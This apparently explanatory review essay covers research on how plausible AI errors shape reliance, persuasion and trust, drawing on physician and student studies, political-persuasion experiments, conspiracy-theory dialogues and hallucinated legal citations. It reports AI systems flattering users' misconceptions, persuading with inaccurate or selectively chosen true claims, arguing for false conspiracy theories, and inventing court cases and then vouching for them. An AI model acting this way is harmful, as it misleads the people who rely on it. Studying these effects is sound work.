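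The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often, and that people defer more to outputs that are harder to verify. It cites a study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built a language-model system that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from medical guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw the system's answer and sources. They had to say whether each source supported the answer before deciding whether to change their own answer.

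The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. No comparison group reconsidered its answers without the AI, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again. The physicians were still no more accurate than the AI.

Chanda and colleagues measured how selectively physicians relied on the system by looking at cases in which either the physician's first answer or the system's answer was right, but not both. Physicians adopted the system's answer in 64% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own in 65% of the cases where they were right. Both rates depended heavily on whether the physicians thought the sources supported the system's answer.

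| | At least one source seemed to support the system's answer | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| System right: physician adopted its answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
| System wrong: physician kept the right answer | 35% (8 of 23) | 92% (23 of 25) |

Unlike most chatbot users, these physicians had to assess every source, which often helped them. They were very good at resisting a wrong answer when they found no support for it. The danger was a source that seemed to support an answer but didn't establish it, such as a passage about the right disease that left out the decisive fact.

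The table doesn't prove that such sources changed the physicians' minds. The physicians judged the sources after seeing the system's answer, so those who had already begun to believe it may have read the sources more favourably. The bottom row also includes only 48 decisions. A stronger test would assign supporting, merely relevant and contradictory sources to answers at random.

Specialists can also sense that an answer is poor without being able to give a better one. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that physicians who saw a biased answer from a model often kept their first diagnosis or did worse. Showing them the model's reasoning didn't reduce this effect. They tended to rate the biased answers poorly, which suggests that they had doubts. But the estimates are extremely imprecise, with one odds ratio of about 46 that could plausibly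 be anywhere from 6 to nearly 5,900.

People also make mistakes by rejecting good advice. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who were wrong at first failed to adopt the system's right answer about a third of the time. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through case descriptions. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians may have dismissed some of its good suggestions or never asked for them, but we can't tell which from these scores.

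### Errors that reach people's work

Judging a single answer is simpler than working with a chatbot on a longer task, in which one accepted error can affect every later step. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a way to measure this effect. Participants completed three tasks with a chatbot and could also use a search engine. The researchers planted plausible falsehoods in the chatbot's responses and measured how much these influenced participants' submitted work. The measure counts an error only if it affects that final work, so a participant who briefly believes a falsehood and then corrects it isn't marked down for it.

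Sycophantic errors are especially hard to notice in such work because the user already believes them. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Invisible Saboteurs* with 24 students new to machine learning. The students had to improve two programs containing planted errors. One program was supposed to identify people with high incomes, but its training data had ten people in one income group for every one in the other. A program can be right about 91% of the time on such data by always predicting the larger group, so a novice who looks only at accuracy may think it works.

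Each student used two chatbots, a sycophantic one that supported their mistaken ideas and one that corrected them. With the sycophantic chatbot, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions and their programs performed worse. They relied on it too much, in unhelpful ways, in 47% of their interactions, compared with 3% for the other chatbot. Yet they rated the two equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference between them.

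These chatbots probably differed more than two ordinary ones would. Bo and colleagues gave the solutions to a separate model and used it to identify students' misconceptions for both chatbots. They instructed one chatbot to go along with the misconceptions, while the other had help identifying them that a normal chatbot lacks. The study therefore doesn't show how much harm typical sycophancy does, but it does show that novices can get much worse help from one chatbot than from another without noticing, even when they have used both.

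## How plausibility and persuasion come apart in experiments

Researchers can measure plausibility just by asking people how likely an output seems to be right. They measure persuasion by comparing the later beliefs or behavior of people who saw the output with those of a control group who didn't.

Suppose one person reads in a chatbot's answer that seat belts save lives, and finds this obvious. Another reads that frozen vegetables are as nutritious as fresh ones, and doubts it.

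| | Seat belts | Frozen vegetables |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before reading | 90% | 20% |
| Belief after reading | 91% | 35% |
| Change | 1 point | 15 points |
| Odds multiplied by | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Thinks the claim more likely true than false | Before and after | Neither before nor after |

The answer about vegetables is far more persuasive, even though the claim about seat belts is far more plausible. The second reader's belief also changed much more when measured in odds, which have no upper limit, so the difference isn't only due to the first reader having little room to rise. An experiment that recorded only whether readers accepted the claims would show no change in either reader.

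The control group matters because people's ratings can drift when they answer the same question twice. The effect of an output is therefore

persuasion = average change with the output − average change without it.

If agreement with the claim about vegetables rises by 15 points among doubters who read the answer, and by 3 points among similar people who read about something else, the answer accounts for 12 of the 15 points.

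Many AI outputs contain both a conclusion and an argument for it. If researchers ask how likely the conclusion is, persuasion is a change in its plausibility. Arguments changed ratings of this kind in the experiment by Palta and colleagues. But researchers often ask how strong or credible the *argument* seemed. Those ratings can differ from persuasion, because a reader may rate an argument highly and barely change their mind about the conclusion, or change it a lot after an argument they rate as weak.

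### Persuading people with many facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models, including GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on one of 707 political issues. They then chatted for about nine minutes on average with a model that tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

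The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions on how to persuade. The most effective one told the model to supply facts and evidence, and it moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to people's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing both worked less well than the plain instruction. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than a point.

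Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the factual claims in the conversations, and a version of it with web search to check them. On a sample of messages, the results agreed well with professional fact-checkers' results. Instructions that led the AI to make more claims also made it more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim.

About 81% of the claims were accurate overall, but methods that increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The table shows the effects of three other changes.

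| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Having a reward model pick the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Training on examples of persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |

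The most persuasive combinations of model and method moved opinions by 15.9 points. Their conversations averaged 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average conversation. They therefore contained roughly seven inaccurate claims instead of one, but also about 16 accurate claims instead of five.

The errors may therefore have been a by-product of making more claims, not the cause of the persuasion. Once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the total number of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate claims made the models more persuasive. They also told one model to make up information, and it was no more persuasive. But that was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

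One explanation for these results is that claims persuade people by seeming well supported. Someone who sees 22 claims in nine minutes has about 25 seconds for each, so a false claim that looks like a fact could be as persuasive as a true one. A system rewarded for persuasion would then have an incentive to add claims even after it had run out of reliable ones. RLHF creates a similar incentive when raters can't check an answer.

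The study can't confirm this explanation because it didn't vary plausibility on its own. Telling a model to use facts may also change its tone, the length of its replies and the points it covers. A model that makes more claims has more chances to mention something that matters to the listener, and may also seem more expert. Participants rated the conversation, but the main analysis doesn't relate those ratings to changes in their opinions. A direct test would keep the claims the same and vary only how well supported they seemed.

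The outcome was also agreement with a political position, which differs from thinking a fact is likely. A person may find every claim about a tax's benefits plausible and still oppose the tax as unfair.

Hackenburg and colleagues predicted that AI could become more persuasive than the best human persuaders because it can produce so much information so quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than a group of competitive debaters that included four world champions.

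### Persuading people with accurate arguments

AI can persuade people without making errors. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group chatted with the model about an unrelated topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

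In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 21% in the treatment group and 1% in the control group, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims from example conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading.

The journal *Science* later warned readers about errors in the paper's data. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the authors had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a mistake in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, and the average reduction in belief is still about 20%. The more detailed figures here are from the original analysis. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan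 Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

Like the vegetable sceptic, most participants were persuaded to change their beliefs but did not accept the model's conclusion. Only 27% of the treatment group ended up below the midpoint of the scale, so nearly three-quarters still thought their theory at least as likely to be true as false.

Later experiments extended the result to other beliefs. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, found that AI conversations reduced belief in election fraud among Republicans who had endorsed such claims. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, report a similar effect on beliefs deeply tied to religious and ethnic identity. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that the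 method can also work on theories that are still emerging.

The AI in these experiments argued only against the theories, so the results don't show that accuracy made its arguments persuasive. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false. The table gives results from the first of four experiments, which had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o with almost no safeguards.

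| | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in belief in the AI's direction | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| People who moved at least 40 points | 7% | 16% |
| Share of the AI's claims that were false | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Rated strength of its arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Rated amount of new information (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |

Participants rated the AI's arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than its arguments against them, but they were not clearly more persuasive. On average, participants' beliefs shifted about equally far in each direction, and very large shifts were more common when the AI argued against the theory.

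The ratings are less certain than the changes in belief. The second experiment gave similar results, but in an analysis of all four experiments, the AI that argued *against* the theories received higher overall ratings. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It also had no control group, because beliefs in earlier control groups had barely changed.

In the third experiment, the researchers told the AI to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11 points when it argued against the theories, but raised it by only 4.6 points when it argued for them. It didn't argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. When it did argue for the theory, it kept about 64% of its earlier effect, apparently by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion. Checking each claim separately wouldn't protect a reader from such an argument.

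### How closely ratings track changes of belief

Researchers on health campaigns have studied for longer how well ratings predict persuasion. Campaign designers often ask people how convincing a message is before using it. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007), which combines earlier studies, found an average correlation of 0.41 between these ratings and the messages' actual effects. If both follow a bell curve, someone who rates a message above average has about a 63% chance of changing more than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

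Part of this relationship may run the other way, from belief to rating. The National Communication Association points out that people who already believe a message may rate it favourably, in which case the rating measures their prior attitude, not the message. Smokers who are trying to quit, for example, may rate anti-smoking advertisements more highly. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* tested both directions on data about messages that appeal to fear. The results favoured the view that ratings come first, but the first two datasets measured everything at once, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

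A correlation across people also doesn't show that the better-rated of two messages will persuade more. Suppose readers give message A an average rating of 4 out of 5 and message B an average of 3. Among the readers of each message, those who give higher ratings also change their minds more. Both messages could still shift their readers' views by 10 points on average, and a campaign would then gain nothing by choosing A for its ratings. The first conspiracy experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues showed roughly this pattern.

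Several recent studies of AI-written text have measured both credibility and persuasion. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read texts about artificial sweeteners, either in the original or after about 100 successive AI rewrites. Readers found the rewritten texts more credible, whether the originals were cautious or assertive, but their intentions to act did not change correspondingly. The paper concludes that AI rewriting may make a text sound more authoritative without making it proportionally more persuasive.

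Hayes and Meader (2026), in *Leading and Misleading*, compared messages written by AI and by people that encouraged sensible or foolish behaviour. The AI messages did better on every measure, but their advantage was smaller for changes in attitude and behaviour. Hayes and Meader conclude that a message's quality is not an effective measure of its persuasiveness. The study was a conference poster, and its abstract gives no figures.

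The features that make an answer plausible may also differ from those that make it persuasive. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), American adults used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate. They found responses more credible when the tone was positive and the content was rich in meaning. References to authority were associated with slightly less extreme climate attitudes. These are correlations, so they don't show that the features caused either outcome.

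Other evidence suggests that plausibility and persuasion are still related. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people, using neutral messages as controls. AI-written messages were more persuasive when readers thought the author had used more facts, evidence and logical reasoning.

People are also unreliable judges of how much an answer has influenced them. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants thought high-confidence and medium-confidence answers had influenced them about equally, but only medium confidence significantly increased how often they switched sides.

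Raters also don't agree much with one another about who is more persuasive. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), crowd workers judged which of two debaters was more persuasive, and their agreement was 0.19 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The overall ranking of the 22 debaters was stable, so averages of many ratings can be consistent even when single ratings are not. But those averages still may not measure which debaters change people's minds.

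### Does an output have to be plausible to persuade?

An output can influence people who know it is false. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in two countries with deepfakes, AI-generated videos of people doing or saying things they never did. Participants found the videos far less believable than genuine articles, but the videos still damaged the reputations of the politicians they showed.

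In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky showed people deepfakes of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression. They warned viewers that the videos were fake, but according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* of the study, a significant share still relied on the videos when judging the person's guilt.

Viewers may decide that a video of a confession is fake but still remember the confession, or assume that nobody would fake one without a reason. If so, they find the video implausible, but it makes the person's guilt seem slightly more plausible. People may also change their behaviour without finding a claim any more plausible, as in the earlier example of the gas leak.

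Repeating a statement can also persuade people without a plausible argument, because of the illusory truth effect. But repetition works by making the statement itself seem more plausible, so it isn't an exception in the way that deepfakes are.

Trust in the source seems to help but isn't essential. In the 2024 study by Costello and colleagues, people with more trust in AI changed their minds more, but belief still fell by an estimated 10 points or so among those with minimal trust in it. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points, and labelling them as written by an AI or a human expert made no difference, although most people believed the labels.

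Sources disagree somewhat on whether it matters if people think they are talking to a human expert. In Tech Policy Press's *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, a researcher reports that people changed their beliefs more when they thought they were talking to a human expert, but not when they thought it was ChatGPT. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that conversations with an AI also reduced these beliefs when people thought it was a human.

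The evidence on emotional appeal is mixed. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found no significant effect of emotional content on persuasion. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared how people changed their minds with how language models judged the same arguments. The models gave too little weight to novelty and emotional engagement and too much to signs of credibility. This suggests that people are persuaded by more than how credible an argument looks, and that developers can't safely use a model's judgments to predict persuasion.

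### Is plausibility enough?

A plausible output that tells people something new may still fail to persuade them if they have a reason to resist it. Some psychologists argue that people hold conspiracy beliefs to satisfy needs such as a sense of control or certainty, and that evidence should therefore have little effect. Costello and colleagues' results count against a strong version of this view, but motivation still seemed to matter. Among people who said the theory was extremely important to how they saw the world, the conversation reduced belief by about 6 points, compared with averages of 12 and 17 points in the two experiments.

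Persuasion can also weaken as people gain experience with a source. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, participants followed a deceptive model's advice less and less over successive questions, while their willingness to follow a truthful model's advice stayed the same.

People who change their beliefs may still not act on the new ones. In their fourth experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 1,272 people to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after a conversation with an AI, and to say how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share who would post in support fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When the AI argued for the theory, the share who would post in support rose by at most 9 points with any of the four models,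 and no increase was statistically significant.

Three of those models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4) raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points, so the weak effect on posting wasn't due to a failure to persuade. The fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to argue for the theories and lowered belief in them. Across participants, the correlation between changes in belief and changes in posting was 0.41 when the AI argued for the theory and 0.34 when it argued against it.

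Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about sharing claims that might be false because this can harm their reputation. Someone whose confidence in a conspiracy theory rises from 50% to 65% has changed their mind considerably, but the remaining 35% chance of being publicly wrong may be enough to keep them from posting about it.

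## What plausible errors do to trust over time

Someone who uses the same chatbot for months forms a view of the chatbot as well as of each answer. Jin and colleagues call trust in one output local trust, and trust in the whole system global trust. A doctor who believes an AI's diagnosis of one patient has local trust in that diagnosis. Whether the doctor keeps using the AI for other patients depends on global trust.

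Jin and colleagues argue that plausible explanations raise local trust but can eventually lower global trust. When users discover that a wrong output came with a convincing explanation, the system has behaved unexpectedly, and they become less able to predict when it will be right.

The argument draws on theories of trust between people. At first, people trust someone because they think that person would be punished for betraying them. Later they trust because they know the person well enough to predict their behaviour, and finally because they believe the person will protect their interests without supervision. On this account, predictability helps even when someone is predictably unreliable. Drivers can work around a navigation app that always gets the same roundabout wrong, but not one that makes unpredictable mistakes in the same calm voice. Jin and colleagues say that a single violation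 of expectations can destroy global trust.

This happens only if users discover enough of the errors. Jin and colleagues consider the objection that many users never will. They reply that trust gained this way is unethical because it rests partly on misleading explanations, and that it can't make a person and an AI together more accurate than the better of the two alone. These are good reasons not to seek such trust, but they don't show that it will fall.

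### How often users notice an error

Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and a user notices one error in ten. The user then notices an error once in every 200 answers on average. If the developer makes the answers more plausible but no more accurate, and the user now notices only one error in fifty, this happens once in every 1,000 answers. In general,

answers per noticed error = 1 ÷ (share of answers that are wrong × share of errors that the user notices).

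| | One error in ten noticed | One error in fifty noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per noticed error | 200 | 1,000 |
| Time between noticed errors, at ten answers a day | 20 days | 100 days |
| Unnoticed errors in that time | 9 | 49 |
| Accuracy, judging only by noticed errors | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Actual accuracy | 95% | 95% |

These are averages, so some users will go much longer without noticing an error. The chance of noticing no errors in 200 answers is about 37% in the first case and 82% in the second.

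A system that was wrong only 1% of the time would also produce one noticed error per 1,000 answers if the user noticed one in ten of its errors. So the user can't tell from noticed errors alone whether a system is very accurate or just very plausible.

The rates of noticing errors in this example are invented, but plausibility can lower the real rates. It did in Wen and colleagues' study, where evaluators noticed a smaller share of a model's errors after the model was trained with RLHF. Those evaluators were looking for errors, so ordinary users presumably notice far fewer.

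Trust may also make people less likely to notice errors. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports that when a chatbot's answer was wrong, people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to reach the right answer. If trusting users check less, they find fewer errors, so they have little reason to trust chatbots less.

When an AI system's errors are plausible, users can trust it for a long time without good reason. They may then discover more errors at once, perhaps when a colleague checks an old report or when they read in the news that the system invents references. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed people about their chatbot use and showed them an example of a hallucination. Some participants hadn't known that chatbots hallucinate. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure".

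### When people learn of every error

Experiments that reveal each error to participants show what happens when Jin and colleagues' premise holds. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) used a betting game with 60 questions. Participants saw a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on their judgment. They then learned whether the AI had been right. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

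On normal questions, the AI was right 70% of the time, and its confidence tended to be higher when it was right (45% to 85%) than when it was wrong (20% to 55%). A control group saw only normal questions. Another group saw ten normal questions, then five that the AI got wrong with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more normal ones.

Participants who saw the confidently wrong answers bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group. They also judged fewer answers correctly (78%, compared with 89%). Bets fell by less when the AI instead gave five right answers with very low confidence.

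Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confidently wrong answers. The table shows how people behaved after question 40, when at least 20 normal questions had followed the errors. The last column instead covers question 19 onwards.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet | Judgments that were correct | Earnings per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8¢ | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.4¢ | 88% | 4.8¢ |
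| 3 | 5.9¢ | 82% | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 5.3¢ | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 5.8¢ | 84% | 2.9¢ |

A single confidently wrong answer didn't destroy trust, at least with a few cents at stake. Its effect was small and not statistically significant. After five such answers, people still bet less at the end of the game, although their judgments were almost as good as the control group's. They had apparently learned to read the AI's confidence again but were still reluctant to bet on it.

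The loss of trust also spread to other subjects. In a version with trivia and mathematics questions, the AI was confidently wrong about only one subject. Bets fell by an estimated 0.94 cents on that subject and 0.53 cents on the other.

These bets are an imperfect measure of global trust. People bet on their own judgment of each answer, including when they thought the AI was wrong, so a low bet partly shows that they no longer knew how to interpret the AI's confidence. The game also lasted less than seven minutes on average, which is too short to show whether trust would recover over weeks.

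Losing trust in a system can lead to worse results if the system is usually better than the person using it. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that people's trust generally rose as they saw a system perform well. Their trust dropped after the AI led them to a worse answer than their own, and they then did worse on the next task.

#### How the error comes to light

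Trust also seems to depend on who corrects the error. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) compared ways of correcting a social chatbot's mistake. When the chatbot corrected itself, its credibility didn't suffer, although some participants' trust didn't fully recover. When a webpage or a second, expert chatbot corrected it, participants learned the right answer but thought less of the first chatbot. Some decided that its earlier friendliness had been manipulative. People who have accepted a plausible error will often learn of it from another source, which is more damaging than a self-correction.

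On some tasks, people can see an error without anyone correcting it. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), people used a chatbot for help with computer security settings. Participants in a pilot study trusted it less in general after seeing that its directions didn't match their screens. In the main study, one participant lost all trust in it after opening the wrong application, though the mistake was their own. Others trusted the chatbot enough to excuse bad advice, or judged it afresh on each task. Trust can therefore depend more on whether something visibly goes wrong than on whether the advice is good.

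### When nobody reveals the errors

Most chatbot users don't find out after each answer whether it was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

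The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it disagreed with every participant. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how often the assistant changed people's minds in the fifth conversation.

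| | Assistant always right before | Assistant always wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure participants, told the answers (Experiment 1) | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure participants, not told (Experiment 2) | 90% | 89% |
| Confident participants, told the answers (Experiment 3) | 67% | 21% |
| Confident participants, not told (Experiment 3) | 38% | 48% |

Participants who learned the answers trusted the always-wrong assistant much less. Among those who didn't, the assistant's record made no statistically significant difference to how often it persuaded them (38% versus 48%). Experiment 3 is the strongest evidence because the researchers randomly decided which of its 420 participants would learn the answers. They also chose a final question that each participant had answered correctly and with high confidence, so everyone the assistant persuaded gave up a right answer.

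The participants in Experiment 2 were partly aware of the errors. When they disagreed with the assistant in the first four conversations, it persuaded them 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. They also said afterwards that the always-wrong assistant had made more incorrect statements. But this didn't make them more cautious in the final conversation.

People can therefore reject an answer without concluding that the system is unreliable, perhaps because they aren't sure the answer was wrong. This makes Jin and colleagues' premise harder to satisfy, because users may need confirmation of an error, as well as a suspicion, before their global trust falls.

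An assistant that is always wrong is very different from a commercial chatbot. If people don't adjust to four wrong answers out of four, they seem even less likely to adjust to one in twenty. However, these conversations lasted only minutes, while regular users see hundreds of answers and have more chances to learn.

Trust in the assistants started high. In the first conversation of Experiment 1, the always-right assistant persuaded 80% of the people who disagreed with it, and in the fourth it persuaded 95%. For an assistant that was right half the time, the figure fell from 77% to 54%. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly begin by trusting an AI and lose that trust if they see evidence of errors. In Experiment 2, where people saw no such evidence, the assistants' persuasiveness did not change from one conversation to the next.

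A fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Everyone who received advice learned the correct answers. In the final conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if all its earlier advice had been right and 55% if half of it had been wrong. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, which is not a significant difference. Errors that people know about may therefore reduce an AI's persuasiveness more than a person's.

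Trust can also grow during use. *Authorship Drift* (2026) followed 302 people as they wrote with a language model. Their trust rose by 0.11 points per turn on a seven-point scale, or about one point over ten turns, while their confidence in their own ability fell by a similar amount. The added trust may have been earned, since the model could have been helping them.

Older evidence counts against the first step of Jin and colleagues' argument, that plausible explanations raise trust. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) tested classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, with accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%. Explanations didn't increase people's stated trust in any of them, and reduced it for the most accurate one. People distrusted the least accurate classifier whatever explanation it gave, but its errors were hard to miss because it was nearly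 always wrong. Failing to notice errors is most serious with systems that are usually right.

### Errors found in courts, journals and newsrooms

Court cases provide unusually good records of AI errors because the opposing side has a reason to look for them. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in court documents, most often citations of cases that don't exist. It generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material.

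Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) put it at 2,334 by 23 November 2026. Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026) notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, who may have no lawyer to check what they file.

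The total is still growing, but new cases have become less frequent. Robert reports 462 new cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth, with more than five weeks of that quarter left. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools, and thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

The number of recorded cases depends on how many documents people write with AI, how often the AI is wrong and how often a court notices, so a fall could mean fewer errors or less noticeable ones. Invented cases are relatively easy to notice because a judge can search for them. Hicks says AI's legal mistakes also include arguments that "quietly hurt the client", which a judge wouldn't find by searching for the cited case. Since lawyers' use of AI seems to be rising, invented cases have probably become rarer per document, but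 we can't tell from the database whether other errors have become rarer too.

In science, invented citations can survive review. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 were hallucinated. Moderators of online archives and journals caught only a fraction of them. A scientific paper, unlike a court filing, has no opponent trying to win a case by finding the mistake.

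AI answers about the news can have many faults that readers are poorly placed to find. In a 2025 study, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, found a significant problem in 45% of AI assistants' news answers. We can't tell from this figure how many of the problems ordinary readers would have noticed, or how their trust would have changed.

### Who loses trust

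When people discover an error, they may lose trust in the system that made it, in AI generally or in the person who passed it on. In court cases involving AI errors, the person who passed the error on usually bears the consequences. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York in which two lawyers cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

When their opponents and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers at first defended them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Sarkar (2024) recounts in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that they had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and appeared in legal databases. The lawyers kept trusting ChatGPT after its answers were directly challenged because they had checked those answers with ChatGPT itself.

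The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented decision. According to Charlotin, the judge punished them for failing to correct the record promptly as well as for the original error.

Writers and companies can also damage their reputations by passing on AI errors. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a reporter who lost a job for publishing quotes that an AI had invented, and a book about AI and truth that contained several false or misattributed quotes. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, 2026) reports that a publication by the consulting firm KPMG contained AI hallucinations. These cases don't show how much trust readers, clients or colleagues lost.

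If people mainly blame the user for an AI's error, they may keep trusting the system. A judge who sees an invented citation may reasonably conclude that the lawyer was careless, because checking citations is part of a lawyer's job. The developer may then lose little trust over its system's errors.

There is also some evidence on whether changes in trust spread between levels. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' experiment, a system's errors in one subject lowered trust in its answers on another, but the experiment involved only one system. The survey participant who came to doubt "every answer AI has ever given me" seems to have lost trust in AI generally. Sarkar predicts that credibility could also suffer if users discover that a model's explanations don't describe how it reached its answers, but doesn't measure this.

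Ryser and colleagues asked people directly how hallucinations had affected their trust in language models. The survey ran from December 2024 to January 2025 and had 192 participants, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland or Austria. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% said they had experienced hallucinations. The effects on trust were mixed:

| Reported effect on trust | Share of users |
|---|---|
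| No change | 49% |
| Minor decrease | 20% |
| Significant loss | 31% |

Participants who reported "no change" in trust didn't necessarily trust these systems highly. Some said they had been sceptical from the start, and others may never have noticed an error. The researchers recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and email, so the percentages may not apply to the public. Participants also had to remember how much they used to trust these systems, which is less reliable than asking them before and after an error.

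### Why growing use doesn't show growing trust

AI use is growing, though one might expect it to fall if plausible errors were destroying trust. Hicks cites a survey by the legal news service Law360 Pulse in which 96% of summer associates, law students working temporarily at firms, used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% in 2025. Hicks also cites a 2026 survey by Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research tools, in which many law students worried about relying on AI. The surveys covered different people, so they can't show a change in trust, but they suggest that people can worry about relying on AI and still use it.

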